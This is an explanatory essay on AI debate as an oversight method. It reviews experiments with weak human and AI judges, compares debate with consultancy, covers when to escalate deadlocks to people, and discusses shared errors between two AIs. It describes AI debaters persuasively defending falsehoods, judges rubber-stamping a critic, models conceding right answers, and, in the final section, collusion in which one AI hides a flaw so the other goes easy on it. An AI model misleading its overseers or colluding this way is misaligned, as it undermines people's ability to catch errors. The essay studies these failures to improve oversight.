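A debate between two AIs is useful only if the judge can tell which of them is right. In training, the judge is usually a smaller AI, and in everyday use it is often a person who knows less about the question than either AI. Results from experiments with such judges have ranged from large gains to losses. Much of this variation comes from how researchers designed the experiments, especially what information they withheld from the judge and what they compared the debate with.

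### The usual experiment

The researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer and give each debater an answer to defend. The debaters are usually copies of the same model, so they are equally strong. Each debater writes a few short speeches, and a judge who doesn't know the right answer picks one. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

A judge who scores 80% after a debate might have scored 80% without one, so researchers need a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one AI argues unopposed, though the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, since a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

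In most of these experiments, the researchers also assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. This matches the debates, where one debater always defends a wrong answer. But it makes the consultant a much worse adviser than an AI that answers as well as it can. A fairer version, called open consultancy, lets the AI argue for the answer it would have given on its own.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

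The first successful studies used judges who lacked information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about short stories they had not read. The debaters, also human, had read the stories and could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Many consultancy errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

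*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates between language models about stories the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. Making both debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy.

Hiding the story from the judge makes debate look better than it is. Suppose two AIs, X and Y, debate why a ferry captain in the story refuses to sail. X says the captain fears a storm, and Y says he hasn't been paid. Y then quotes a line in which the captain asks the harbour office for three months' wages. The judge can now answer, but only because Y supplied a sentence that anyone with the story could have found alone.

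*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. People who use adversarial dialogue are more often in this position. The clothing shop's owner could read both software designs in full and still not know whether either would work.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested AI judges that could see the whole problem, using mathematics, coding, logic and questions that included images. Debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. It was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako similarly found that debate did not meaningfully improve judges' accuracy over consultancy, either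 when GPT-5-mini argued before GPT-5-nano or when Qwen3-8B argued before Qwen3-4B.

The debaters in these experiments could mostly write what they liked. No rule made them split a claim into parts and commit to each, as X had to do with its 4,000 loaves. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. The theorems about debate do not cover free-form debate, so a poor result here counts against it more than against the structured games. The result still counts against the proposal, because two AIs told to find faults in each other's work will normally argue in free form.

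Michael and colleagues also warned that on some questions, both debaters' best strategy leads to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and they expected a stalemate. Under the proposal, calling in a human would not resolve that deadlock.

### A critic the judge can use

In their later experiment, Elasky and colleagues used stronger models and a different format, and some judges gained a great deal. A proposer solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether the solution was correct and argued for that view. A weaker model then read the exchange and judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment compared this with open consultancy, which had the same solution and defence but no critic.

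The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem. The researchers used hidden tests and answer grids to check which solutions were right. An update in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added more than 700 competition math problems.

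The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. For solutions of one type, say the wrong ones,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, FP is the number of right ones it rejects, and FN is the number of wrong ones it accepts. The same formula gives an F1 for right solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 61 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 61%. Its F1 is 0.76 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

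The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Problems | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
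| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On puzzles and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, and the judge overruled too many right solutions when it read only the proposer's defence. Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often.

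The maths results look weaker when we compare debate with showing the judge only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 with the solution alone, 68.2 when it also heard the proposer defend that solution (consultancy), and 74.6 with debate. The judge would have done just as well without hearing any argument, but Elasky and colleagues count the result as a success because debate beat consultancy. Of the three maths pairings, only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than with the solution alone.

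In one programming task, a critique helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree, a branching diagram with one root, from n points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected the request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1, and gave the case n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

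Elasky and colleagues note that the judge did not need to become a programming expert, because it only had to check one small claim. Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that debate would narrow disputes in this way. But in a dialogue between peers, the proposer would also read the counterexample and repair its program, so this dispute would never reach a human, and those that do will be harder to judge.

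### Better than the judge, and open to checking

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

A small calculation shows what the judge can gain. Suppose the judge alone is right with probability a, the critic is right with probability c, and the judge adopts the critic's verdict in a fraction f of cases, whether or not the critic is right. The judge's accuracy is then

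a + f(c − a).

The gain, f(c − a), is zero if the critic is no better than the judge or if the judge ignores it. Suppose the judge alone is right 70% of the time (a) and the critic 85% (c). If the judge always follows the critic, it will also be right 85% of the time. To be more accurate than the critic, it has to follow good objections more often than bad ones. If it is right in 95% of the cases where the critic is right and 50% of the cases where the critic is wrong, its accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 88%.

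In the three successful pairings, judges that saw a critique scored within three points of the critic. They adopted the critic's judgement but added little to it. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no real lead over the judge, scoring 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair.

The unsuccessful judges also checked less when a critic was present. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of the sampled debates. In the three successful pairings, the rate was at least 88% in both consultancies and debates.

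In one failure, the gpt-oss critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when n was zero. The judge wrote in a table of checks that the program handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Even judges that seem to check the critic's claims may be relying on the critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given type that it classifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably just "rubber stamping", which is a little too strong. A judge that only copied the critic would have scored zero when the critic was wrong, and the critic probably made its mistakes on the hardest problems. Still, a judge that relies this heavily on the critic offers protection only while the critic is honest.

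Debate helps less when the judge is stronger. When the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge of the same size as the debaters, the score for consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score for debate stayed at about 83. The advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. X and Y could ask a third, equally strong AI to settle their disputes, but this evidence suggests that it would judge nearly as well after hearing only one of them.

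One critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The benefit did not come from giving the judge more text. On code, adding a second consultant that solved the problem separately and defended its own solution made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

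This counts against long exchanges when answering, and it agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that debating AIs improve mostly in their first exchange. It does not show that dialogue is useless, because the proposer in this experiment could not change its solution. Elasky and colleagues also did not test whether the later speeches would be useful in training.

The format was not fully adversarial, because the critic could agree with the proposer. A commenter on the June update who had worked on adversarial debate called the format "a scaffolded grader" and asked for tests in which the AIs compete. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was collaborative. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, and the team replied that plain accuracy had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings. The experiment is therefore good evidence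 about an independent second opinion, but weaker evidence about an opponent rewarded for winning.

In all eight rows, the critic and judge come from the same developer, so they probably share some blind spots. The answers were also easy to mark. In trial debates on maths, models often reached a correct final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute the reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong. A business plan has no final answer to mark, and nobody has yet tested whether one good critique would help a judge as much with one.

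### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues used judges who started without strong opinions, but people who have to settle real disputes often have them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged specific claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical masks do.

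GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 sessions and a lone consultant in another 448. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. Each judge gave a verdict before and after the exchange.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
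| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its ten-point lead over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, whom the consultant made worse. Among the sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

The lead also depends on a consultant that is wrong half the time. According to the detailed results, judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth, and in about 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If the consultant were right with probability r, their accuracy would be roughly

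0.84r + 0.37(1 − r).

The judges' estimated accuracy exceeds the 70% they reached with debate once r is above about 0.7. If an AI chose its own answers and was right on about 90% of such claims, its judges would reach about 79% without debate. The estimate assumes that the AI would argue just as well for answers it chose itself. So debate is more useful for protecting judges from an adviser that may be wrong or dishonest than for getting more from a reliable one.

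Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated confidence and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard just one AI and would have scored better by always saying "50%".

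AI judges did at least as well as the people. AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% for those without such instructions. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on claims about climate change to see whether the results held on another disputed subject.

Results for AI judges were less favourable in a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). It collected 507 judgements from people and over 75,000 from AIs about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

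Roughly half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each judge saw only one debate, which was about the specific claim.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may have been a rebound from an unlucky start. The judges corrected many of their errors but were still unreliable, since 57.6% is a poor score when there are only two options.

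Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

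Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The study's title makes the commercial models sound worse than they were. They answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left little room to improve, and even afterward they were far more accurate than the human judges.

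The AI judges were instructed to hold a false belief. With this instruction, Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after. The judges were also told to change their minds if they heard strong reasons, but a model may have kept playing its part, so the result is hard to compare with the judgment of a person who sincerely believes something false.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. This explanation is consistent with the results for the small models that lost accuracy and with Elasky's result for the stronger judge. It fits the human judges less well, because they were presumably furthest below Opus 4.5 on these subjects and debate still helped them. The researchers treat the explanation as tentative because they did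 not directly vary the gap in ability.

The study also found that correct views had no visible advantage in open discussion among near-identical AI judges. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view gave it up only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% for the right view and 25.8% for the wrong one.

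### Stronger debaters and better persuaders

Judges differ from debaters in ability, and one debater may also differ from the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap between judge and debaters with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player wins with probability

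1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for general ability and another for each side of an oversight game. They call the overseer the Guard and the system it oversees the Houdini. Game ratings are low and flat among models too weak to play, rise in a straight line above some level of general ability, and level off once models have mastered the game. The slopes of these lines show whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve.

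In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were Houdinis, and the questions were ones people often answer with common misconceptions. The judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat as their ability increased. A stronger model is better at defending a falsehood, but its equally strong opponent is better at exposing one, so the two improvements roughly cancel. This is the best experimental support for using equally capable debaters, because there would be no reason to expect a flat rating if the improvements didn't cancel. However, the game assumes that both debaters really try to win.

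The researchers also calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, where each AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. With a total gap of 400 points, oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, which is too low to rely on. The rate was between 9% and 14% for the three other games tested: a hidden-role game, a search for deliberate flaws in code, and a wargame. All four rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

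The AIs' persuasive skills don't cancel out if X is the better persuader. Suppose that defending the truth adds 200 points to a debater's rating with a certain judge. When X and Y are equally persuasive, the truth wins 76% of debates. If X is 200 points more persuasive and each AI is right half the time, the truth wins 91% of debates when X defends it but only 50% when Y does, an average of about 70%. If X's lead is 400 points, the figures are 97% and 24%, an average of about 60%. X wins most of its debates in both cases, so an owner who saw only the results might conclude that X is usually right.

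Two AIs that solve problems equally well may not be equally persuasive, just as the best solver in *MathDuels* was not the best at setting problems. AI is also already very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is evidence that AI can influence people, but not that it gives good advice, because an argument can raise money without being right.

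An opponent does seem to reduce that influence. When Rahman's consultant argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the right answer, about half of them switched. In debates, where one AI always defended the falsehood and the other opposed it, 12% to 20% of such judges switched, depending on their initial confidence. But both debaters were GPT-4o, and an opponent much worse at arguing would presumably protect the judge less.

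When designers assign the answers that the two AIs defend, they can test whether the judge is responding to the evidence or to one AI's skill. The AIs argue each question twice, switching sides in between. If the judge chooses the same AI both times, the judge is responding to that AI's skill and not to the evidence. Designers cannot run this test on live disputes under the proposal, because each AI defends its own answer. They would have to run it beforehand, on questions with known answers that are as hard as the ones the AIs will face.

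## When should a human step in, and what can a human settle?

The judges in those experiments ruled on every exchange. Under the proposal, people see only the deadlocks, so X and Y need a rule for when to stop arguing and call in a person. If they call too early, people do work the AIs could have done themselves, and if they call too late or never, wrong answers go through unreviewed.

### Recognising a deadlock

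*HCP-MAD*, a system that combines debate and voting among different models, uses a program to detect when a debate is stuck. The program compares the two AIs' answers after each round and ends the debate if they disagree for two rounds in a row without either changing its answer. It also catches pairs that keep swapping answers with each other. A limit on the number of rounds ends all other debates. *HCP-MAD* then asks more AIs to vote, but the same rule could be used to bring in a person.

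The program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy with multiple-choice questions. For short written answers, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another AI, which counts different spellings and abbreviations as agreement but not partial overlap. Two software designs nearly always overlap only partly, so X and Y would have to list their decisions, such as what to do when the link fails, and compare them one at a time.

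The simplest rule is to have a human step in after a fixed number of rounds, but this treats a pair that is making progress the same as one that is stuck. It is better to have the human step in when the AIs stop changing their answers, though an AI may keep its answer for two rounds while finding a much better reason for it. Neither rule helps when the AIs agree on a wrong answer.

Low confidence might reveal some of those cases. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss ten-option questions from eight fields and give a probability for every option. The researchers averaged the probabilities and shortlisted every option above a threshold. They set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the right option would make the shortlist about 95% of the time. If the shortlist has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several,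 a person chooses among them, and if it has none, a person reviews the whole question.

After four rounds, the models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. A person would have reviewed 480 of these (82%), because the shortlist had more than one option. But a person would also have reviewed about 1,095 of the 3,434 questions (32%) where the models agreed on the right answer, which is more than two correct answers for every error they had a chance to catch. A much simpler rule, sending a question to a person whenever the top probability is below 95%, flagged 79% of the errors and 27% of the correct answers.

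The amount of work left to people varied by field. When the system acted as soon as one option remained, it left 94% of law questions to people but only 2% of maths questions. The final law shortlists averaged almost seven of the ten options, which is little help to the person choosing. In maths, the shortlist flagged only four of the 35 unanimous errors.

Discussion also made the models more confident, including when they were wrong. For 95% of the law shortlists to contain the right answer, Wang and colleagues had to include options with a probability as low as 2% before the discussion and 0.3% after it. Raw confidence is therefore a poor trigger for human review. Designers have to check how often answers at a given confidence level were right on similar questions with known answers, which may not exist for new kinds of question.

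High stakes can justify calling a person whatever the AIs report about themselves. Suppose a review costs c, an error costs L, and the reviewer finds an existing error with probability h. Reviewing is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than

c / (hL).

If a review costs £50 and finds 80% of errors, and an error costs £5,000, a review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 1.25%. If an error could cost £5 million, that threshold drops to about one in 80,000. Nobody could show that two AIs are that reliable on a new kind of question, so a person should review every answer to such a question when an error could cost that much, even if X and Y agreed from the start.

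### What the human receives

The person could read the whole transcript or only the point on which the rest depends. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle that shows the difference. Two models must work out how to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and choose the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chooses 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chooses 6 and argues for five rounds that avoiding fractions is simpler, but the only complete calculation it offers is 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7.

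A person could just check whether 3 × 7 + 3 uses all four numbers instead of reading all ten speeches. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of disputed premise, step or smaller question the crux of the disagreement.

Whoever describes the crux can influence the verdict. For example, GPT-4o might have told the person that the dispute was about whether a solution should contain fractions. Both AIs should therefore approve the description or write one each, and the person should be able to consult the transcript. In one of their designs, Chen and colleagues told debaters to look for decisive tests, where failing the test overturns the result. Such a test is suitable for a person because they can run it without judging the rest of the argument. An obfuscated argument has no such crux, because Y can only report that something is wrong somewhere.

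### Resolving disagreements instead of debating

Jiang and colleagues tested whether AIs do better when they work towards agreement. From three very difficult tests, they collected 620 multiple-choice questions that one AI in a pair had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

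In the debates, each AI had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, each AI listed every conflict between the two arguments, said which side was stronger on each, and then kept its answer or switched to the other AI's. This exchange ended when the AIs agreed or after five turns. The table shows how often the judge's final answer was right.

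| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both AIs | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger AI's original answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two AIs' answers, which would have scored 50%. Resolution did much better than debate, but on average it was slightly worse than always taking the stronger AI's original answer. For GPT-4o and Claude, resolution was also worse than letting the judge read separate advice from each.

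The judges contributed little to the result for resolution. The two AIs reached agreement in 607 disputes, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of them. Only 12 disputes stayed open. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often the two AIs settled on the right answer, and it gives little idea of how well anyone could judge a dispute they had left open.

This supports letting X and Y concede, as the experiments by Chen and colleagues did. It is weaker evidence against asking them to find faults, because the debaters in this study could not change their answers however good the objections were. The result also depended on the judges, since with GPT-4o and Claude, resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about three points for stronger ones. A knowledgeable person might therefore learn more from an open argument than from a summary of what the AIs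 agreed on.

The stronger AI in each pair was right in about 65% of the disputes, so the two AIs were not quite equally capable on these questions. When the researchers selected questions so that each AI was right about half the time, resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. They did not test human judges, and they assumed that both AIs were trying to find the truth.

An "agreement trap" is an exchange that ends with both AIs on the wrong answer. The published scores imply that more than 200 of the 619 completed exchanges ended this way. GPT-4o gave way especially easily, adopting Claude's answer, right or wrong, in 86% of its recorded moves. Calling in a human only when the AIs reported low confidence would have missed many of the traps. GLM and Kimi could rate their confidence as low, medium or high, and their calibration scores imply that they chose "high" for at least four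 in five of the wrong answers they settled on.

### How many disputes reach a person

Suppose X and Y answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. As in the earlier example, each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, so they disagree on 4,200 questions. If their exchanges settle 90% of the disagreements, people have to review the remaining 420. At half an hour each, that takes 210 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for checking every answer.

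The number also falls if the AIs concede too easily. The right-hand column below shows the case where they settle 98% of disagreements, about the same share as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but choose the correct side less often.

| | Careful exchange | Hasty agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements left for people | 420 | 84 |
| Disagreements the AIs settle | 3,780 | 4,116 |
| Share of those they settle correctly | 80% | 70% |
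| Disagreements settled wrongly | 756 | 1,235 |
| Questions both AIs got wrong at the start | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers that no person sees | 1,656 | 2,135 |

The hasty pair saves people 168 hours but lets through 479 more errors than the careful pair. A manager who looked only at the number of deadlocks would think the system had improved. Even with the careful pair, people see 420 disputes, while four times as many wrong answers never reach them. In more than half of those wrong answers, both AIs made the same error from the start. The rest come from disagreements in which the AIs settled on a wrong answer.

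*L-MAD* (2026), a study of AI debates about law, includes an example of hasty agreement. One AI misread an exception in a legal article, two others replied only that they agreed, and the misreading remained through the rest of the debate. A rule that brings in a lawyer when the AIs deadlock would not have helped, because they never disagreed.

People can estimate the hidden errors by checking a random sample of settled disagreements. If they check 200 and find 40 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 15% and 25%. Checking 200 takes another 100 hours at the same pace, and the method works only if they can recognise a wrong answer. They would also need to sample questions on which X and Y never disagreed.

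### What can settle a dispute

The clothing shop could face several kinds of dispute. Each requires something different from the person who receives it, not always a verdict.

| What settles it | Example | The person's job |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker or test | Can both warehouses sell the same coat? | Confirm that it is the right test |
| An experiment | Do customers return after the shop cancels an order? | Approve the cost and the method |
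| Expert judgement | Could the shop's staff maintain this system for ten years? | Find someone with relevant experience |
| A choice of values | Is it worse to lose a sale or to break a promise? | Decide |

A dispute that a software test can settle should rarely reach a person, because the AIs can usually run the test themselves. If a dispute needs an experiment, neither the person nor the AIs can settle it by reasoning alone. The accuracy of human judges matters most in disputes that depend on expert judgement, and in studies that accuracy has often been poor.

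Many real disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. The owner's choice between losing a sale and breaking a promise may depend on whether the owner believes that angry customers never come back. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* recommends testing the factual assumptions behind moral disagreements. If nearly every customer returned after an apology, the owner might stop worrying about the cancellations. X and Y should therefore separate out the factual parts of a dispute before asking anyone to choose. Otherwise an AI could protect a weak factual claim by presenting it as a matter of taste, or present a choice of values as a technical recommendation.

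Sometimes the right decision is to leave a dispute unresolved. Samuel Bowman, who was studying debate at New York University and Anthropic, included this in the research plan he described in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A judge in his scheme can stay at 50–50 even if one debater argued much better, because that debater may still not have proved its case. He was content to leave many debates unresolved as long as the judge was right about the others.

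Suppose a judge rules on all 420 deadlocks and is right 80% of the time, and so makes 84 errors. If the judge rules only on the 150 clearest cases and is right about 95% of the time, the judge makes seven or eight errors but leaves 270 disputes unresolved. This tradeoff is good when people are choosing which molecules to study as possible drugs, because they can skip doubtful ones. The shop still has to act when a customer orders a coat, so it would need a cautious default for unresolved disputes.

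Judges also have to know when they are unsure. In Michael and colleagues' study of human debates, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, even after Bowman's team had worked with them for months.

An audience member asked Bowman what would happen if both AIs were confidently wrong. He replied that the human would have to check everything, including the sources and the logic, and that a successful debate would often be close to a proof. He expected this to be very expensive and suggested that a small group of highly trained judges might do it, mainly to verify safety. The proposal would cost far less because people would look only at deadlocks, but they would not check answers the AIs agreed on, even if both AIs were wrong.

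### How often rival scientists settle a dispute

Scientists who disagree have tried something similar, called adversarial collaboration, in which they run a study together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists the steps: the researchers identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, collect it jointly and publish the result whoever it favours. Some teams also appoint a neutral arbiter.

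In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who championed the method, described a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed experiments and predicted results that she agreed would contradict her theory. The results came out as he predicted, but within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile them with her view. When she designed a test of his theory and it went against him, he did the same. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a scientist's IQ. It is much easier to explain a result once it is known than to foresee that explanation.

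His three later experimental collaborations all had messy results, and in each one both sides made predictions that failed. He came to think this was useful, because each side had pushed for experiments that could embarrass the other.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody reported that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and the researchers knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. Most participants still thought the work was better than their usual research. Every participant came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the record across all projects is probably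 worse.

Even a large experiment may not produce a winner. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and the team studied 256 people. Neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and the team declined to declare a winner. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* points out that the predictions were peripheral to the theories, so supporters can more easily give up a prediction and keep the theory. X and Y could make the same mistake by choosing a test that is easy to run but has little to do with their real disagreement.

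These scientists had strong reasons to defend their views, and many had done so for years. Most disputes between X and Y would come from ordinary mistakes and be much easier to settle. The few that remain after a careful exchange may be more like the scientists' disputes, and *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. People asked to settle these deadlocks should expect some to stay open.

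AIs can also make the opposite mistake and give in too easily. GPT-4o, for example, gave up right answers as well as wrong ones. Written commitments could help with both problems. Before a test, X and Y would each write down which result would change their answer. Afterwards, a fresh copy of each AI would see only that record and the result, and could decide whether the prediction had failed. The copy would have less reason to defend the original argument or to please the other side.

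Rivals can also make progress without either side winning. Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions for trusting such intuition, although their basic attitudes stayed the same. The shop's owner reached a similar answer by refusing orders for wedding dresses and accepting the rest. When X and Y are stuck, a person can ask them under what conditions each would be right. That may be easier to settle than which is right in general.

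## What if the two AIs make the same mistakes or collude?

Under the proposal, people hear only about disputes, so nobody reviews a mistake that X and Y agree on. For example, both designs for the clothing shop assume that the stock records match what is on the shelves. If a thief has taken the last coat, either system will still sell it. X has no reason to attack Y's design on this point, because its own design has the same fault.

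This is a shared error, a mistake both AIs make unintentionally because their makers built or trained them alike. It would be collusion if Y noticed the problem with the records but kept quiet so that X would go easy on Y's design. Either way, the owner would see a design that both AIs recommend. But the remedies differ, since an AI with different blind spots might catch a shared error, while preventing collusion depends mostly on incentives.

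### When errors overlap

Suppose again that X and Y are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AIs are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate AIs fail on exactly the same questions. For X and Y, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

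| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 9% | 19.5% |
| X and Y disagree | 42% | 21% |
| Both right | 49% | 59.5% |
| Best accuracy from choosing between their answers | 91% | 80.5% |
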